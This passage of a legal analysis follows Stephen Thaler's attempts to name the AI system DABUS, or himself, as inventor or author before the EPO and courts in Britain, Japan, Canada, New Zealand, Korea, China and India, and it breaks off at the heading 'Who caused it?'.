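The EPO grants patents under a treaty, the European Patent Convention, which requires an applicant to name the inventor. An applicant who is not the inventor must also state how they obtained the right to the patent. That right belongs to the inventor or the inventor's "successor in title".

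On 21 December 2021 the EPO's Legal Board of Appeal dismissed two appeals by Thaler, one about the container (J 8/20) and the other about the light (J 9/20), in almost identical decisions. In *J 0009/20* (2021), the board held that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity, meaning the ability to hold rights. It relied on dictionaries, which define an inventor as a person, and on the treaty, which gives the inventor a right that a machine can't hold.

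Thaler argued that the public has a right to know how an invention came about. The board found no such right in the treaty, since inventors can ask the EPO to leave their names off the published patent and nobody else has a say.

As a fallback, Thaler had offered a form that named no inventor and claimed the patent for him as "the owner and creator of DABUS". The board agreed that the duty to name an inventor arguably doesn't apply if no human invented anything, because the rule exists to protect inventors' rights. But Thaler still had to explain where his own right came from. He couldn't be DABUS's successor, because a successor takes over a right that somebody else already had, and DABUS never had one. Lord Justice Arnold had made much the same point in London three months earlier.

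The board then considered whether this was too harsh, since it might leave some patentable inventions with nobody entitled to the patent. It decided not to relax the rules, partly because it was "not aware of any case law" that would stop the user or owner of a device involved in inventing from naming himself as the inventor. It added that applicants may explain in the description how the invention was made.

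Thaler's lawyers relied on these remarks for the next four years, arguing that, in light of the 2021 decision, owning, using and training DABUS was enough to make him the inventor. But the board had said only that it knew of no case against naming an owner or user. It hadn't ruled that owners and users qualify, and it hadn't considered what Thaler himself had done.

The board nearly didn't explain its decision. Thaler hadn't paid two fees by the day of the hearing, so his applications had technically lapsed, and the board would have considered written reasons a waste of resources. The EPO later revived the applications at his request. According to the EPO's *Press Communiqué of 6 July 2022 on decision J 8/20* (2022), the board issued its reasons in the container case on 5 July 2022.

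The board also found that the EPO had made a procedural mistake by refusing the applications before the end of the sixteen months Thaler had to name an inventor. It excused the mistake because nothing he had done since suggested he would have used the extra time to name a person.

### How Thaler came to name himself in Europe

The day before that hearing, Thaler filed a divisional application for the container, which let him keep seeking a patent for it at the EPO after he lost. He eventually tried eight versions of the inventor designation on this application.

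The refusal by the EPO (2024) records the first six versions. In June 2022 Thaler named DABUS again, with a fallback stating that he was "unable to identify the inventor". In August he dropped DABUS, made the fallback his first choice and added a new fallback, which named him as inventor "by virtue of being the owner of the AI system". On 22 December 2023 he replaced all of these with a form that simply gave his name, but he attached an addendum headed *A machine called "DABUS" conceived of the present invention* and put a similar note at the start of the description. In October 2024 he added two softer versions, which said he had "caused" DABUS to conceive the container, an idea he took from the German ruling of June 2024.

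The examiners rejected these last three versions on 25 November 2024, finding that the form and the addendum were "mutually exclusive". Thaler's side argued that the two could differ without contradicting each other, because the form gave the legal assessment of his professional representative, while the addendum gave the views of Thaler, a legal layman. The examiners replied that nobody had signed the addendum, and that a representative is in any case responsible for everything filed on a client's behalf.

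Thaler also cited his duty of candour to the US patent office. He argued that he couldn't name himself as the inventor in Europe after telling the US office that it was DABUS. The examiners answered that his duties to other offices had no bearing on a European application. Crouch, in *DABUS AI Again Denied European Patent*, accepted that each patent system applies its own law but pointed out that the systems also form a single cooperative one. The argument had lost most of its force by the time Thaler filed the addendum of December 2023. The US Supreme Court had refused to hear his patent case eight months earlier, so it seems unclear which American patent he was still protecting.

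### The five versions on appeal

Thaler appealed with the same three versions and added two more. Technical Board of Appeal 3.2.07 dismissed the appeal on 5 February 2026. The Artificial Inventor Project mistakenly attributes this ruling to the Legal Board, which decided the 2021 cases. The 2026 appeal went to a technical board because this time the examiners, rather than the department that checks formalities, had refused the application.

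The EPO's *T 0528/25* (2026) deals with the five versions in the order Thaler preferred them:

| Version | What Thaler filed | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Form names Thaler. Addendum: DABUS "conceived" the invention, and he is "not an inventor under traditional criteria". Similar note in the description. | Refused | The addendum contradicts the form. |
| First fallback | Form names Thaler. Addendum: he "had caused" DABUS to conceive the invention, and DABUS identified what was new in it. The description mentions only that the file contains more information. | Refused | DABUS still appears to be the inventor. |
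| Second fallback | Same form and addendum, with the original description. | Refused | Same reason. |
| Third fallback | No addendum. The form itself states, in German, that Thaler caused DABUS to generate the invention. | Refused | On this particular form, the added words leave it unclear whether DABUS is an inventor too. |
| Fourth fallback | Form names Thaler, with nothing added. | Not considered | He filed it too late. |

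The board concluded that an applicant can, in principle, name a person as the inventor even when an AI system has done most of the work. The treaty doesn't exclude AI-generated inventions from patents, but it does require a legally capable inventor, so if no person could count as the inventor, nobody could patent them. The board added that developing an invention with AI takes "some human input or influence", so there may be a person who made a "causal contribution" and can be regarded as the inventor.

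The first half of this reasoning explains why a human inventor would be convenient, but not why there is one. The second half has the same gap as the German decision, because a person can influence a result without inventing anything. The board declined to decide what kind of contribution is enough. "Causal" sounds more generous than the American test of conception. The board described its view as in line with the German ruling.

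None of this helped Thaler, because the board treated the case as a matter of interpreting the documents he had filed. He argued that the addendum couldn't change who the form named, because he hadn't ticked the box for additional inventors on a supplementary sheet. The board answered that the addendum was part of the form, because he had titled it "Addendum" and headed it "Designation of Inventor".

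The softer addendum failed mainly because of the word "conceive". Thaler's lawyers had wrongly told the examiners that "caused DABUS to conceive of the invention" was a literal translation of the wording the German court had accepted, which used the verb *generieren*, "to generate". The board doubted that the two phrases mean the same thing. The difference matters because conceiving an invention is what an inventor does, whereas a machine might generate a design without being the inventor. Thaler had also kept the sentence crediting DABUS with identifying what was new, which would have been a problem whichever verb he used.

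### Why the plain form came too late

The EPO had been inviting Thaler to file the last version for years. At the hearing in November 2024, after the examiners had rejected every request on file, the chairman asked whether Thaler had another. His side said no, and asked the examiners to discuss their other objections and rule on them. The chairman replied that there was nothing to discuss without a valid request and invited Thaler to file a new one, but he declined again.

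Thaler filed the plain form on 12 January 2026, after the appeal board had told him that it expected to reject the other versions. At that stage of an appeal, a board admits changes only in exceptional circumstances. Thaler argued that no precedent showed how to name a human inventor while acknowledging that AI was involved, and that the examiners' decision had surprised him. The board pointed out that the examiners had only confirmed their preliminary view, and that the 2021 ruling had already made this option obvious.

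The board also had a practical reason. If it accepted the form, it would have to send the case back to the examiners, because they had never decided whether the container qualified for a patent.

In May 2024 the examiners told Thaler that his application didn't explain what a "fractal profile" was, since it gave neither the fractal dimension nor the procedure for calculating the shape. They thought his statement that the container's wall wouldn't be a pure fractal left a manufacturer with even less to go on. A drawing of two supposedly identical containers showed a bulge on one where the other had a hollow. The examiners also thought the invention lacked an inventive step, because the fractal wall had no technical effect compared with an earlier container. These were preliminary views, and Thaler disputed the earlier objection that he hadn't disclosed enough. But they are hard to reconcile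 with the project's claim that both inventions had been found new, non-obvious and useful in Britain.

The board left open whether the EPO would have accepted the plain form if Thaler had filed it in time. The law firm CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* reports that the board noted that this version "prima facie overcomes" the problem, but the board wrote "even if" it does. Crouch thought the dispute would seemingly have ended if Thaler had named himself. That must be right for a new applicant, but it's less certain for Thaler, because the examiners had refused to look at the form in isolation from his other statements on file, and by 2024 he had made a great many.

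The ruling appears to end the European case. The EPO's online record, *T 0528/25 (Designation of inventor/DABUS) of 05.02.2026* (2026), shows no petition for review, and the project lists the EPO among the places where it has no further appeal.

### The British divisional

Thaler made the same change to a British application on the same day. This application was a divisional of the international filing that had entered the British system in April 2021, so it was separate from the two that went to the Supreme Court. He filed it on 10 May 2022 and identified nobody as the inventor. That July he sent a second version of Form 7, the British form for naming inventors, with a letter in which he stated that he didn't believe he was the inventor.

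On 22 December 2023, two days after the Supreme Court ruled against him, Thaler filed a third Form 7 naming himself as the inventor. He attached the addendum he was sending to the EPO. According to the High Court of Justice, which quotes the text, he left in the reference to "this European patent application".

Andrew Bushell, a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office, rejected the form on 13 August 2024. He wrote that the office had "clear evidence on file that Dr Thaler has never believed he is the inventor", so it couldn't accept his "latest change of mind".

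Thaler thought the UK office had already conceded the point. At the Supreme Court hearing in March 2023, Lord Kitchin had asked the office's barrister, Stuart Baran, whether it would or could have objected if the application had gone ahead in Thaler's name. Baran agreed that "there would have been no objection, we wouldn't be here today". He explained that the office doesn't ask whether the named person or a colleague made the invention, or check the electoral roll to see whether the person exists.

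The exchange probably prompted Lord Kitchin's comment in the judgment that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a tool. But both men were talking about a case in which Thaler would have named himself from the beginning. Bushell held that Baran's answer didn't oblige the office to disregard what Thaler had since told it. In the High Court, Abbott accepted this and didn't press the argument that the office had to accept any form with Thaler's name on it.

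Thaler had also changed his case less than Lord Kitchin's comment required. He named a different inventor on the form but gave the same account of how the inventions came about, in which DABUS was much more than a tool.

### Can a statement of belief be wrong?

Michael Tappin, a barrister sitting as a deputy High Court judge, dismissed Thaler's appeal on 1 September 2025. The law requires an applicant only to identify the person "whom he believes to be the inventor", and Thaler had now identified a human. The judge therefore had to decide whether the office could reject such a belief without investigating it.

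He held that it could if the statement was "obviously defective", a phrase he took from Lord Kitchin. For example, an applicant might name himself and Dr X as inventors but add that Dr X devised the invention and that he is her employer. The applicant may be entitled to the patent, but his own statement shows that he isn't an inventor, and the office can see this without investigating.

Thaler explained that his belief about the facts hadn't changed, only his understanding of the law. Tappin didn't find this logical, because the Supreme Court had confirmed that a machine can't be an inventor but hadn't changed what makes a person one. If Thaler's contribution was enough to make him the inventor in December 2023, it had also been enough in 2019, when he denied that any person was the inventor.

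Still, Tappin accepted that people can change their minds for illogical reasons. He therefore set aside everything Thaler had filed earlier and looked only at the papers of 22 December 2023, a more generous approach than Bushell's. The outcome was the same, because those papers repeated Thaler's usual account that DABUS had conceived the inventions by itself and recognised them as new. Under British law the inventor is the "actual deviser", and Tappin thought this description clearly pointed to DABUS.

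Abbott's best argument was that nobody knows how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated invention. It might be enough to train the system, to own it, to cause it to produce the invention, or to be the first person to appreciate the output. With the law so unclear, Thaler could reasonably believe he qualified. Abbott cited American guidance and the German and Swiss rulings in support.

Tappin declined to say what contribution is enough to make someone an inventor, and noted that the foreign material came from different legislation. He relied instead on Thaler's admission that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria", which in his view could only mean that Thaler hadn't contributed enough to be even a co-inventor.

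That reading is a little too strict. Someone might write "traditional criteria" because he thinks newer criteria should apply, which was more or less Abbott's argument. But the rest of the addendum supports the judge. In it, Thaler wrote that DABUS had conceived the inventions independently. He did not claim that causing DABUS to produce them made him their deviser, or give any other reason for thinking he had devised them.

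### The price of being open

Thaler complained that the office was treating him worse than applicants who conceal what their machines did. Tappin agreed that somebody who kept quiet would have met no objection. IPKat commented that Thaler seemed to be "the victim of his own honesty". Tappin suggested that a rule requiring applicants to disclose AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but said this wasn't a matter for him.

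A reader of the blog thought the court should have accepted the new form. The reader argued that if a machine can't be an inventor, somebody else must have been. Thaler said he was that person and nobody disputed it, so the reader thought his earlier mistake about DABUS shouldn't count against him.

This is close to what the German courts decided and has the same weakness, because a ruling on the meaning of "inventor" doesn't change what Thaler had said about his own role. The reader also assumed that every invention has a human inventor. Lord Justice Birss, the judge most sympathetic to Thaler in the earlier British case, had expressly rejected that assumption.

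### The missed deadline

Thaler would probably have lost the British patent even with a perfect form, because of a second dispute about dates.

An applicant can file a divisional only while the parent application is pending. Thaler's parent application entered the British system on 16 April 2021, and he had two months to name an inventor but never named an acceptable one. Under the Patents Act, the office must then treat the application as withdrawn. Bushell held that this happened on 17 June 2021, almost eleven months before Thaler filed the divisional.

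Thaler argued that the parent application was still pending until the office ruled against it on 24 May 2022, two weeks after he filed the divisional. He had some reason to feel aggrieved, because the office had written to him in August 2021 asking for a form by October, as if the application were still pending, and its register gave the end date as 25 May 2022. Bushell called the register entry an error. Thaler's barrister at first argued that the letters had misled his client, but dropped the point after questions from the judge.

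Tappin agreed with Bushell. The Act provides that an application lapses when the applicant fails to meet the requirement, and it doesn't mention any decision by the office. On Thaler's reading, applicants could extend their deadlines by asking for a hearing, and would gain more time whenever the office was busy. Thaler also claimed that the office had deprived him of a possession, in breach of his human rights. The judge replied that a patent application is a conditional right, which has value only while the applicant meets the conditions.

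Without divisional status, the application would be treated as filed in May 2022 instead of October 2018. Thaler's own parent application was already public by then, so the inventions were very likely no longer new.

### The refusals of permission to appeal

Thaler changed lawyers and asked for permission to appeal. Tappin at the High Court of Justice refused permission in a second judgment on 21 November 2025, describing the grounds as "lengthy and in places incoherent or misconceived".

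The main new argument was that the office may read only Form 7 itself and must ignore an addendum. Thaler's new lawyers gave no legal basis for this, and it would have had the odd result that an applicant could name himself as the inventor on one page and deny it on the next. They also proposed defining the inventor as whoever causes something to be made that nobody has made before, a definition they conceded was "gnomic". It would have made Thaler the inventor, but Tappin couldn't remember anyone arguing it at the hearing and saw no real prospect that it would succeed.

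Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal directly. The project reports that the court turned him down, but gives no date or reasons.

### Why similar words passed in Germany

The German Federal Court of Justice had accepted a form naming Thaler as the person who caused DABUS to generate the invention. The EPO refused his third fallback request, which used exactly the same German wording.

The Technical Board explained this by comparing the two forms. The German form is also for applicants who are the sole inventor, and Thaler had entered on its second page that the inventor was the applicant. The EPO form has a printed note that it is for cases where the applicant is not the inventor, or not the only one. A sole inventor can instead indicate this in the request for a patent. Because of this, the board thought a reader of the EPO form couldn't be certain that Thaler meant to name only himself.

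This is the least convincing part of the EPO decision. The added wording names one human being and describes what he did with a machine, whichever form it appears on. The board accepted that the form might be unobjectionable with only Thaler's name on it, so the printed note alone wasn't enough to make the designation unclear. The board's objection therefore also depended on the added wording, which the German court had considered legally irrelevant. On his final version, Thaler crossed out the printed note but also removed the added wording. If he had kept the wording, the board would have had to decide whether the form was really the problem.

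His other versions would probably have failed in Germany too. In *X ZB 5/22* (2024, English translation), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected a form naming Thaler when he also wanted the description to state that an AI had created the invention. In the addendum he filed in London and at the EPO in December 2023, he went further and denied being an inventor by the usual standards.

No British court has ruled on the German wording. The project says the British appeal concerned applications that listed Thaler because he had caused the inventions, and Abbott argued in court that this might be enough. But Thaler never wrote on the form or in the addendum that he had caused them. The office would have much less to object to if a British applicant stated only that he had caused an AI system to generate his invention.

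## How did patent offices and courts in Asia, Canada and New Zealand answer?

Japan, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and China all refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. Most of their reasons also appeared in the American and British cases: the law assumes that an inventor is a person, a machine can't hold rights, and only the legislature can change this.

A few courts gave new reasons for ruling against Thaler. Japan's courts held that nobody can patent what a machine invents alone, whoever the application names as inventor. A New Zealand judge thought the wording of the country's patent law was broad enough to cover an AI, but he ruled against Thaler because of the law's history. A court in Seoul didn't believe that DABUS had invented anything without human help.

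### Japan

Thaler's international application, which named DABUS as the inventor, entered the Japanese system on 5 August 2020. On 30 July 2021, the day Justice Beach accepted DABUS as an inventor in Australia, the Japan Patent Office ordered Thaler to enter a human name, according to *No AI Inventors* (Okumura, 2025). He let the deadline pass, and the office dismissed the application that October. An internal review took another year and left the dismissal in place, so Thaler sued in March 2023.

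Thaler argued that the word "invention" in Japan's Patent Act covers what an AI produces without human involvement, and that an applicant shouldn't have to name a human as the inventor.

The Tokyo District Court (2024) ruled against him on 16 May. Shiga International Patent Office's *IP High Court Case Regarding Patent Inventorship* (2025) reports that the judges relied on the Intellectual Property Basic Act, which describes inventions as the product of human creative activity. A summary of the case for a WIPO meeting gives two more reasons from the Patent Act. The Act requires the inventor's name, which assumes the inventor is human. It also grants patents to the "person who has made an invention", which can't mean an AI because an AI can't hold rights.

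The Basic Act argument is new but not very strong, since the definition's drafters may just have been describing the inventions they knew about. The Patent Act itself gave the appeal court better support.

That court, the Intellectual Property High Court, dismissed Thaler's appeal on 30 January 2025. Most courts had started with the meaning of "inventor". In its official summary, the Intellectual Property High Court (2025) started with the right to a patent:

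1. Patents exist only because the Patent Act creates them. The same is true of the "right to obtain a patent", which somebody must hold before the office can grant one.
2. Only two provisions establish when this right arises and who holds it first. Article 29 gives it to the person who made the invention. Article 35 lets an employer hold it from the start if an employee made the invention.
3. Both provisions assume a human inventor, so the right arises only when a human being is the inventor.

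Ishikawa and Hattori (2025), in *IP High Court Says “AI cannot be an inventor”*, add that the Act has no procedure for granting a patent on any other basis. They also see a clue in the wording of Japanese application documents, where applicants enter the inventor's *shimei* (a human being's name) rather than a *meisho* (typically the name of a company or other entity).

Much of this resembles the Australian appeal court's reasoning, in which the chain of rights starts with a human inventor. But the Japanese ruling also rules out the option Lord Justice Birss had favoured in London, a patent with no named inventor, because in Japan no right to a patent arises without a human inventor. Yabe (2025), in *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, points out that the dispute was formally only about how to fill in a form, but the court used it to examine who can be an inventor.

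The second step in the court's reasoning is the weakest. The court relied partly on the article on employees mentioning only human beings, but an article about employees would hardly mention anyone else. A stronger argument is that the Act has no rule for who would get the patent on a machine's invention, so a court that accepted DABUS would have had to write one itself.

Thaler also complained that the office was demanding something impossible, and that the demand would encourage people to enter false names. The judges replied that the first complaint holds only if machine inventions are patentable, which they had just denied. According to Okumura, they acknowledged that applicants might name someone who wasn't the true inventor, but said the legislature should fill this gap.

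They left the larger question to the legislature too, including whether patents on AI inventions should carry the same rights as patents on human ones. They doubted that extending the existing Act to AI inventions would necessarily serve its purpose of helping industry develop. Justice Beach had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar purpose in the Australian Act.

The ruling applies only to inventions that an AI makes autonomously. Someone who uses AI as a tool may still qualify as the inventor in Japan, though Ishikawa and Hattori note that people are still debating how much that person must contribute.

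Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026, two days after the US Supreme Court turned down his copyright case. SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law, reports that this made the High Court's judgment final and binding.

### Canada

Canadian law lets only "the inventor or the inventor's legal representative" apply for a patent, and applicants must give each inventor's name and postal address. The Canadian Patent Office's *Thaler, Stephen L. (Re)* (2025) records that the office objected to DABUS in November 2021. The office said Thaler could try to overcome the objection by declaring himself the machine's legal representative, which he did in July 2022.

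The office referred the application to its Patent Appeal Board, which reasoned that if there is no valid inventor, there are no rights for a representative to take over. The Commissioner of Patents, Konstantinos Georgaras, adopted the Board's recommendation and refused the application on 5 June 2025.

The Board couldn't rely on the word "person" alone, because in Canadian statutes it normally includes companies. So it looked for provisions in which an inventor can only be a human. One bars patent office staff from dealing in patents, except for inventions they made themselves or patent rights they inherited. Another allows joint inventors to go ahead without a colleague who refuses to continue or can't be found. A word normally keeps the same meaning throughout a statute, so the Board took "inventor" to mean a human everywhere. The American appeal court had used much the same method with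 the Copyright Act three months earlier.

Thaler again argued that the meanings of such words change over time, now citing "calculator" as well as "computer". The Board accepted that those words might cover both people and machines, but found no evidence that "inventor" had changed in the same way.

He also cited cases in which courts had applied old laws to new technology. In 1880 an English court held that a telephone was a telegraph. Canadian courts had since treated an online newspaper as a newspaper and a fibre-optic line as a cable. The Board replied that fibre optics are a new kind of cable, but an AI isn't a new kind of person. It also distinguished what people can patent, which can grow with technology, from who can hold the rights.

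The same distinction also rebuts Thaler's use of *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* in the United States. The Canadian precedents were less helpful to him. In 2002 Canada's Supreme Court refused a patent on a genetically modified mouse, and the Board borrowed a phrase from that judgment when it wrote that including an AI "would involve a radical departure" from what "inventor" means.

### Goodwill, bitcoin and the accession argument

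The British courts had rejected accession partly because the rule applies to physical things such as calves. In Canada, Thaler tried to show that property can also produce something intangible for its owner, as when a business generates goodwill or a computer mines bitcoin.

The Board answered that people create goodwill through their work in the business, and that mining equipment doesn't make bitcoin, because the network's software issues the coins and pays them to the owner as a reward for a service. It conceded that intangible things can be property, but said none of Thaler's cases involved a piece of property producing an intangible thing that then belonged to its owner.

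The bitcoin reply is a little narrow, since the owner gets the coins only because the machine did the work. But the argument still fails, because the network's rules give the coins to the owner and the Patent Act has no equivalent rule for inventions.

Thaler also compared DABUS to an employee whose inventions belong to the employer from the start. The Board found this hard to reconcile with his claim that DABUS was his property. It added that Parliament had shown no sign of wanting to separate inventors into humans, who have a right to their inventions, and machines, which could never have one.

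### The evidence on investment

The Board said policy wasn't part of its task but checked the evidence anyway. Thaler had submitted seven documents to show that refusing patents on AI inventions would reduce investment in AI and in new drugs. One was a history of AI. Two described the huge cost of training AI models but didn't connect investment with patents. The other four covered drug development, and the Board found nothing in them about an AI inventing a drug by itself. One of those four found thousands of patents belonging to drug companies that used AI between 1995 and 2019.

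The Board was right that the documents didn't prove his point. But the thousands of patents don't disprove it either, because they presumably named human inventors and so are little evidence of what a company would do if no human qualified.

### The Canadian appeal

Thaler filed his notice of appeal with the Federal Court on 5 December 2025, the last day of the six months he had to appeal the refusal. Lenczner Slaght's *DABUS Down, Not Done* (2025) sets out his grounds. He argues that his own application is evidence that the word "inventor" is changing, because this is "the first time in human history" that machines have been able to invent. He repeats the accession argument and accuses the Board of hindsight bias, saying it is easy to look back at an earlier technology and assume that existing law obviously covered it.

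The complaint about hindsight is reasonable. Plenty of people in 1880 probably didn't think a telephone was a telegraph. But the judges in that case had statutory definitions broad enough to include telephones, whereas Canada's Patent Act doesn't define "inventor". Thaler's application is also poor evidence that the word's meaning has changed, because it shows only how he uses it.

Thaler wants the court to declare that DABUS is an inventor and that he is entitled to what it creates. Lenczner Slaght thinks he is unlikely to get all of this, partly because he hasn't asked the court simply to send the case back to the Commissioner. Elmallah, Reingold and Burns (2025) expected a single judge to hear the appeal in the second half of 2026 (*Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI as an Inventor on a Patent*). No report of a judgment had appeared by early December.

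### New Zealand

Among the cases Thaler has lost at every stage, his text-based argument came closest to succeeding in New Zealand. The Patents Act 2013 defines an inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention", the same phrase British law uses. Every earlier New Zealand patent statute since 1860 had described the inventor as a person, but the 2013 definition dropped that word. Thaler's barrister argued that Parliament had made the definition "person independent" at a time when AI already existed.

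(Judge Brinkema had used a similar fact against him in the United States.)

In January 2022 an Assistant Commissioner at New Zealand's patent office ruled against Thaler, reasoning that Parliament would have provided for non-human inventors explicitly if it had wanted them. He noted that no creature on earth other than humans seemed to have made a patentable invention, and that the office had never received one "from other worlds".

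Thaler appealed to the High Court of New Zealand, and Justice Palmer gave judgment on 17 March 2023. He accepted that the definition of "inventor" was wide enough to include an AI. He described the rest of the Act as "strictly ambivalent but leaning in favour of an inventor being a person". One section, for example, limits who can receive a patent, but Thaler wasn't asking for DABUS to receive one.

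Palmer also did not think the Act's purpose settled the matter. He accepted that innovation might be affected if an AI's owner couldn't patent what it invented, but he saw no clear sign that naming the machine as inventor would make a difference. Thaler's side tended to combine the question of whether the owner could get a patent with the question of whether the machine could be named as inventor.

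The reason for the new definition decided the case. As in Britain, the old phrase, "true and first inventor", had come to include importers. Several people complained about this when the government published a draft bill in 2004, and the ministry recommended a new definition that would exclude importers. Nobody seems to have mentioned AI. Palmer concluded that Parliament hadn't meant the definition to cover machines, and that a court shouldn't expand it to do so.

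The British judges used the history of the phrase only to confirm what they already thought the Act meant. Palmer relied on history much more heavily, which gives Thaler something to argue on appeal. New Zealand law provides that legislation "applies to circumstances as they arise", and in 2020 the country's Supreme Court held that the word "object" in the Copyright Act could include a digital file. Palmer mentioned both points but didn't explain why "inventor" should be less flexible, though the Canadian distinction between "what" and "who" might supply the reason.

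He didn't decide whether Thaler owned the invention. He also didn't rule on a fallback wording, because Thaler could ask the patent office to consider it. That wording named DABUS as the deviser but added that Thaler had invented DABUS. The Artificial Inventor Project reports that Thaler has permission to appeal further, and in March 2026 it still listed the case as pending.

### South Korea

The Korean patent office asked Thaler to name a human inventor and invalidated the application when he didn't. He challenged the decision in the Seoul Administrative Court, which ruled against him on 30 June 2023.

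Son reports in *Can AI be named as an inventor in Korea?* that the court didn't accept Thaler's claim that DABUS had invented something without human involvement. The court saw no evidence that anyone had yet built an AI that could decide and act beyond the algorithms and data people gave it. It also found that a person had contributed significantly to training DABUS, and that a patent attorney had collected the sentences and graphs DABUS generated and rewritten them as a patent application.

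This is unusual, because nearly every other court assumed that Thaler's account was true, although the Swiss court expressed similar doubts two years later.

The attorney's role may not matter much, because attorneys routinely rewrite inventors' notes without becoming inventors. It would matter only if this attorney had added something technical, such as the pits and bulges that lock the containers together. The reference to graphs helps Thaler a little, since it suggests that DABUS produced more than the sentence about a fractal bottle. The finding about AI in general describes the technology in 2023, so a court could reach a different conclusion about a later system.

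The Korean court's legal reasons were mostly familiar. Under Korean law, the right to a patent belongs to the "person" who makes an invention, and an AI has no legal capacity. The court added that an invention is by definition a "creation of a technical idea", and that ideas and creation come from human mental activity. The English High Court had made a similar argument about the inventive step, but the appeal judges rejected it. The Korean argument at least rests on the statute's definition, but it assumes that only people can create.

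Unlike the Federal Circuit, the Seoul court also considered policy. According to Syhoon Kim's *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be an Inventor?* (2024), the court worried that human intelligence might atrophy and that patents might protect a few large companies with powerful AI. It saw no good reason to expect that accepting AI inventors would produce more inventions. The court's fears are about as speculative as the benefits that Thaler predicted. Its stronger points were that an owner could keep an invention secret, and that the law didn't seem to stop a person who contributed to an invention by using AI from being named as the inventor.

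The Seoul High Court agreed on 16 May 2024, the same day as the Tokyo ruling. It rejected Thaler's request that it fill a gap in the law by interpretation, and added that only an inventor or the inventor's successor can have the right to a patent, which excludes a machine's owner. Thaler appealed to Korea's Supreme Court that June. The Artificial Inventor Project still listed the case as under appeal in March 2026, and no report of a decision had appeared by early December.

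### China

The Chinese patent office's examination guidelines require inventors to be natural persons and expressly exclude AI systems. ip fray's *China’s top court reinforces human-inventor rule* reports that the office refused Thaler's application and upheld the refusal when he asked it to reconsider.

A table in the law firm Sterne Kessler's *AI Inventorship* gives a different ground, that only "civil subjects" (individuals and entities with civil rights and duties) can have patent rights. That ground stops DABUS from owning a patent, but only the rule in the guidelines stops Thaler from naming it as the inventor.

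Thaler's challenge has been before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court since 2024. It was still pending when ip fray reported in 2026 that China's top court had reinforced the rule that inventors must be human. The top court wasn't deciding his case, but its position makes it hard to see how he could win. ip fray expects future lawsuits to test how much a human must contribute.

### The remaining applications

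The dates are less certain for some other countries. Morrison Foerster listed Taiwan among the places that had turned Thaler down by September 2021, but the same list included Canada, whose office didn't send the objection described above until that November.

Israel doesn't require applicants to name an inventor, so Thaler's difficulty there was presumably showing how he had acquired the right to a patent.

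| Jurisdiction | Body and date | Outcome | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Patent office, apparently by September 2021 | Refused, citing its examination guidelines | No further appeal possible |
| Israel | Court, December 2025 | Ruled against Thaler | No further appeal possible |
| Saudi Arabia | Patent office, by March 2026 | Accepted the forms at first, then refused because an inventor must be a natural person | No further appeal possible |
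| Brazil | Patent office, by March 2026 | Refused | Under appeal in March 2026 |
| Singapore | Patent office, September 2023 | No ruling on DABUS reported | Abandoned, according to WIPO |
| India | Patent office, April 2026 | Ruled against Thaler; its objections included the lack of an inventive step | Refused by the office |

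## Can a law on computer-generated works give Thaler a copyright in India?

Indian law can probably give Thaler a copyright if he applies in his own name. Unlike the American Copyright Act, it specifies who the author of a computer-generated work is. In August 2026 India's Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, found that "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" was original enough for copyright and that this rule pointed to Thaler as its author. Pandit still refused to register the picture because Thaler had named DABUS as the author and would substitute his own name only if the register also mentioned the machine.

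### The rule

Section 2(d) of the Copyright Act 1957 lists who counts as the author of each kind of work. For music it is the composer, for a photograph the person who takes it, and for a film the producer. In 1994 Parliament added clause (vi), on computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works. Their author is "the person who causes the work to be created".

The American courts had to infer from the rest of their Act whether an author must be human, whereas the Indian clause expressly covers computer-generated works and assigns each one an author. But it doesn't specify what counts as causing a work to be created, or whether a machine could be the "person" who does so.

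The Copyright Office had faced the second problem before. According to Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author*, the office accepted an AI painting tool called Raghav as a co-author, then asked the applicant about the tool's legal status and pointed him to clause (vi). The applicant replied that the Act gave the Registrar no power to review his own decisions.

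### Four years to a decision

The office objected to DABUS in July 2023, and Thaler's reply that August didn't satisfy it. According to the Delhi High Court, the office set a hearing for 5 March 2024, Thaler's lawyer asked to move it by ten days, and Thaler then heard nothing for two years. After he petitioned the court, the office sent out a new hearing notice, dated the day before the judge took up the case in April 2026. The judge asked the Registrar to finish within eight weeks of the hearing, if possible. It took about four months. (The court gives the filing date as 29 March 2022, five weeks earlier than the Registrar does.)

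Pandit appointed a senior advocate, Rajeshwari Hariharan, as an independent adviser. He also asked Thaler whether DABUS had designed its own architecture, written its own code and chosen its own training, and if not, who had.

By Thaler's account, which the Indian Copyright Office sets out in its order, he did quite a lot. He took the training photographs, selected thesaurus entries and English sentences, and wrote short descriptions linking the words to the photographs. He says DABUS then produced the picture without a text prompt or human intervention. Thaler called himself the "upstream" cause of the picture and DABUS its "immediate and operative cause".

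### Was the picture original?

Indian copyright protects only original works. In *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*, a case about edited law reports, India's Supreme Court held that a work doesn't have to be novel but needs a minimal degree of creativity, so labour alone isn't enough. In May 2026 the office objected that a neural network completing statistical patterns couldn't meet this standard, because the creativity had to come from human intellectual effort.

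Pandit decided otherwise. He pointed to the picture's particular arrangement of colours, forms and tones, which nobody had given to DABUS in advance, and found nothing on file showing that it copied an earlier work. He relied on Thaler's technical description for this. The order records no comparison of the picture with Thaler's photographs, which would have been the obvious place to look for copying.

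It is harder to say whose creativity the picture shows. Pandit quoted an English case that requires a work to "originate from the author". He considers Thaler the author, but Thaler says he didn't choose the composition. Pandit responded by looking at the whole process, including the inputs Thaler selected, without requiring Thaler to have picked each element of the final image.

In *Originality Without Authorship*, Nanda and Subramanian (2026) doubt that the words "discernment" and "choice", used in *Modak*, can describe a machine that generates random variations and keeps some of them.

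That is a fair reading of *Modak*, but Hariharan had a good reply. If every work needs a human to select its final form, clause (vi) would add very little. It would still cover some works, such as a pattern whose overall design a person chose while a program filled in the details. But Parliament presumably intended it to cover more than that when it gave computer-generated works their own clause.

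### Who caused it?

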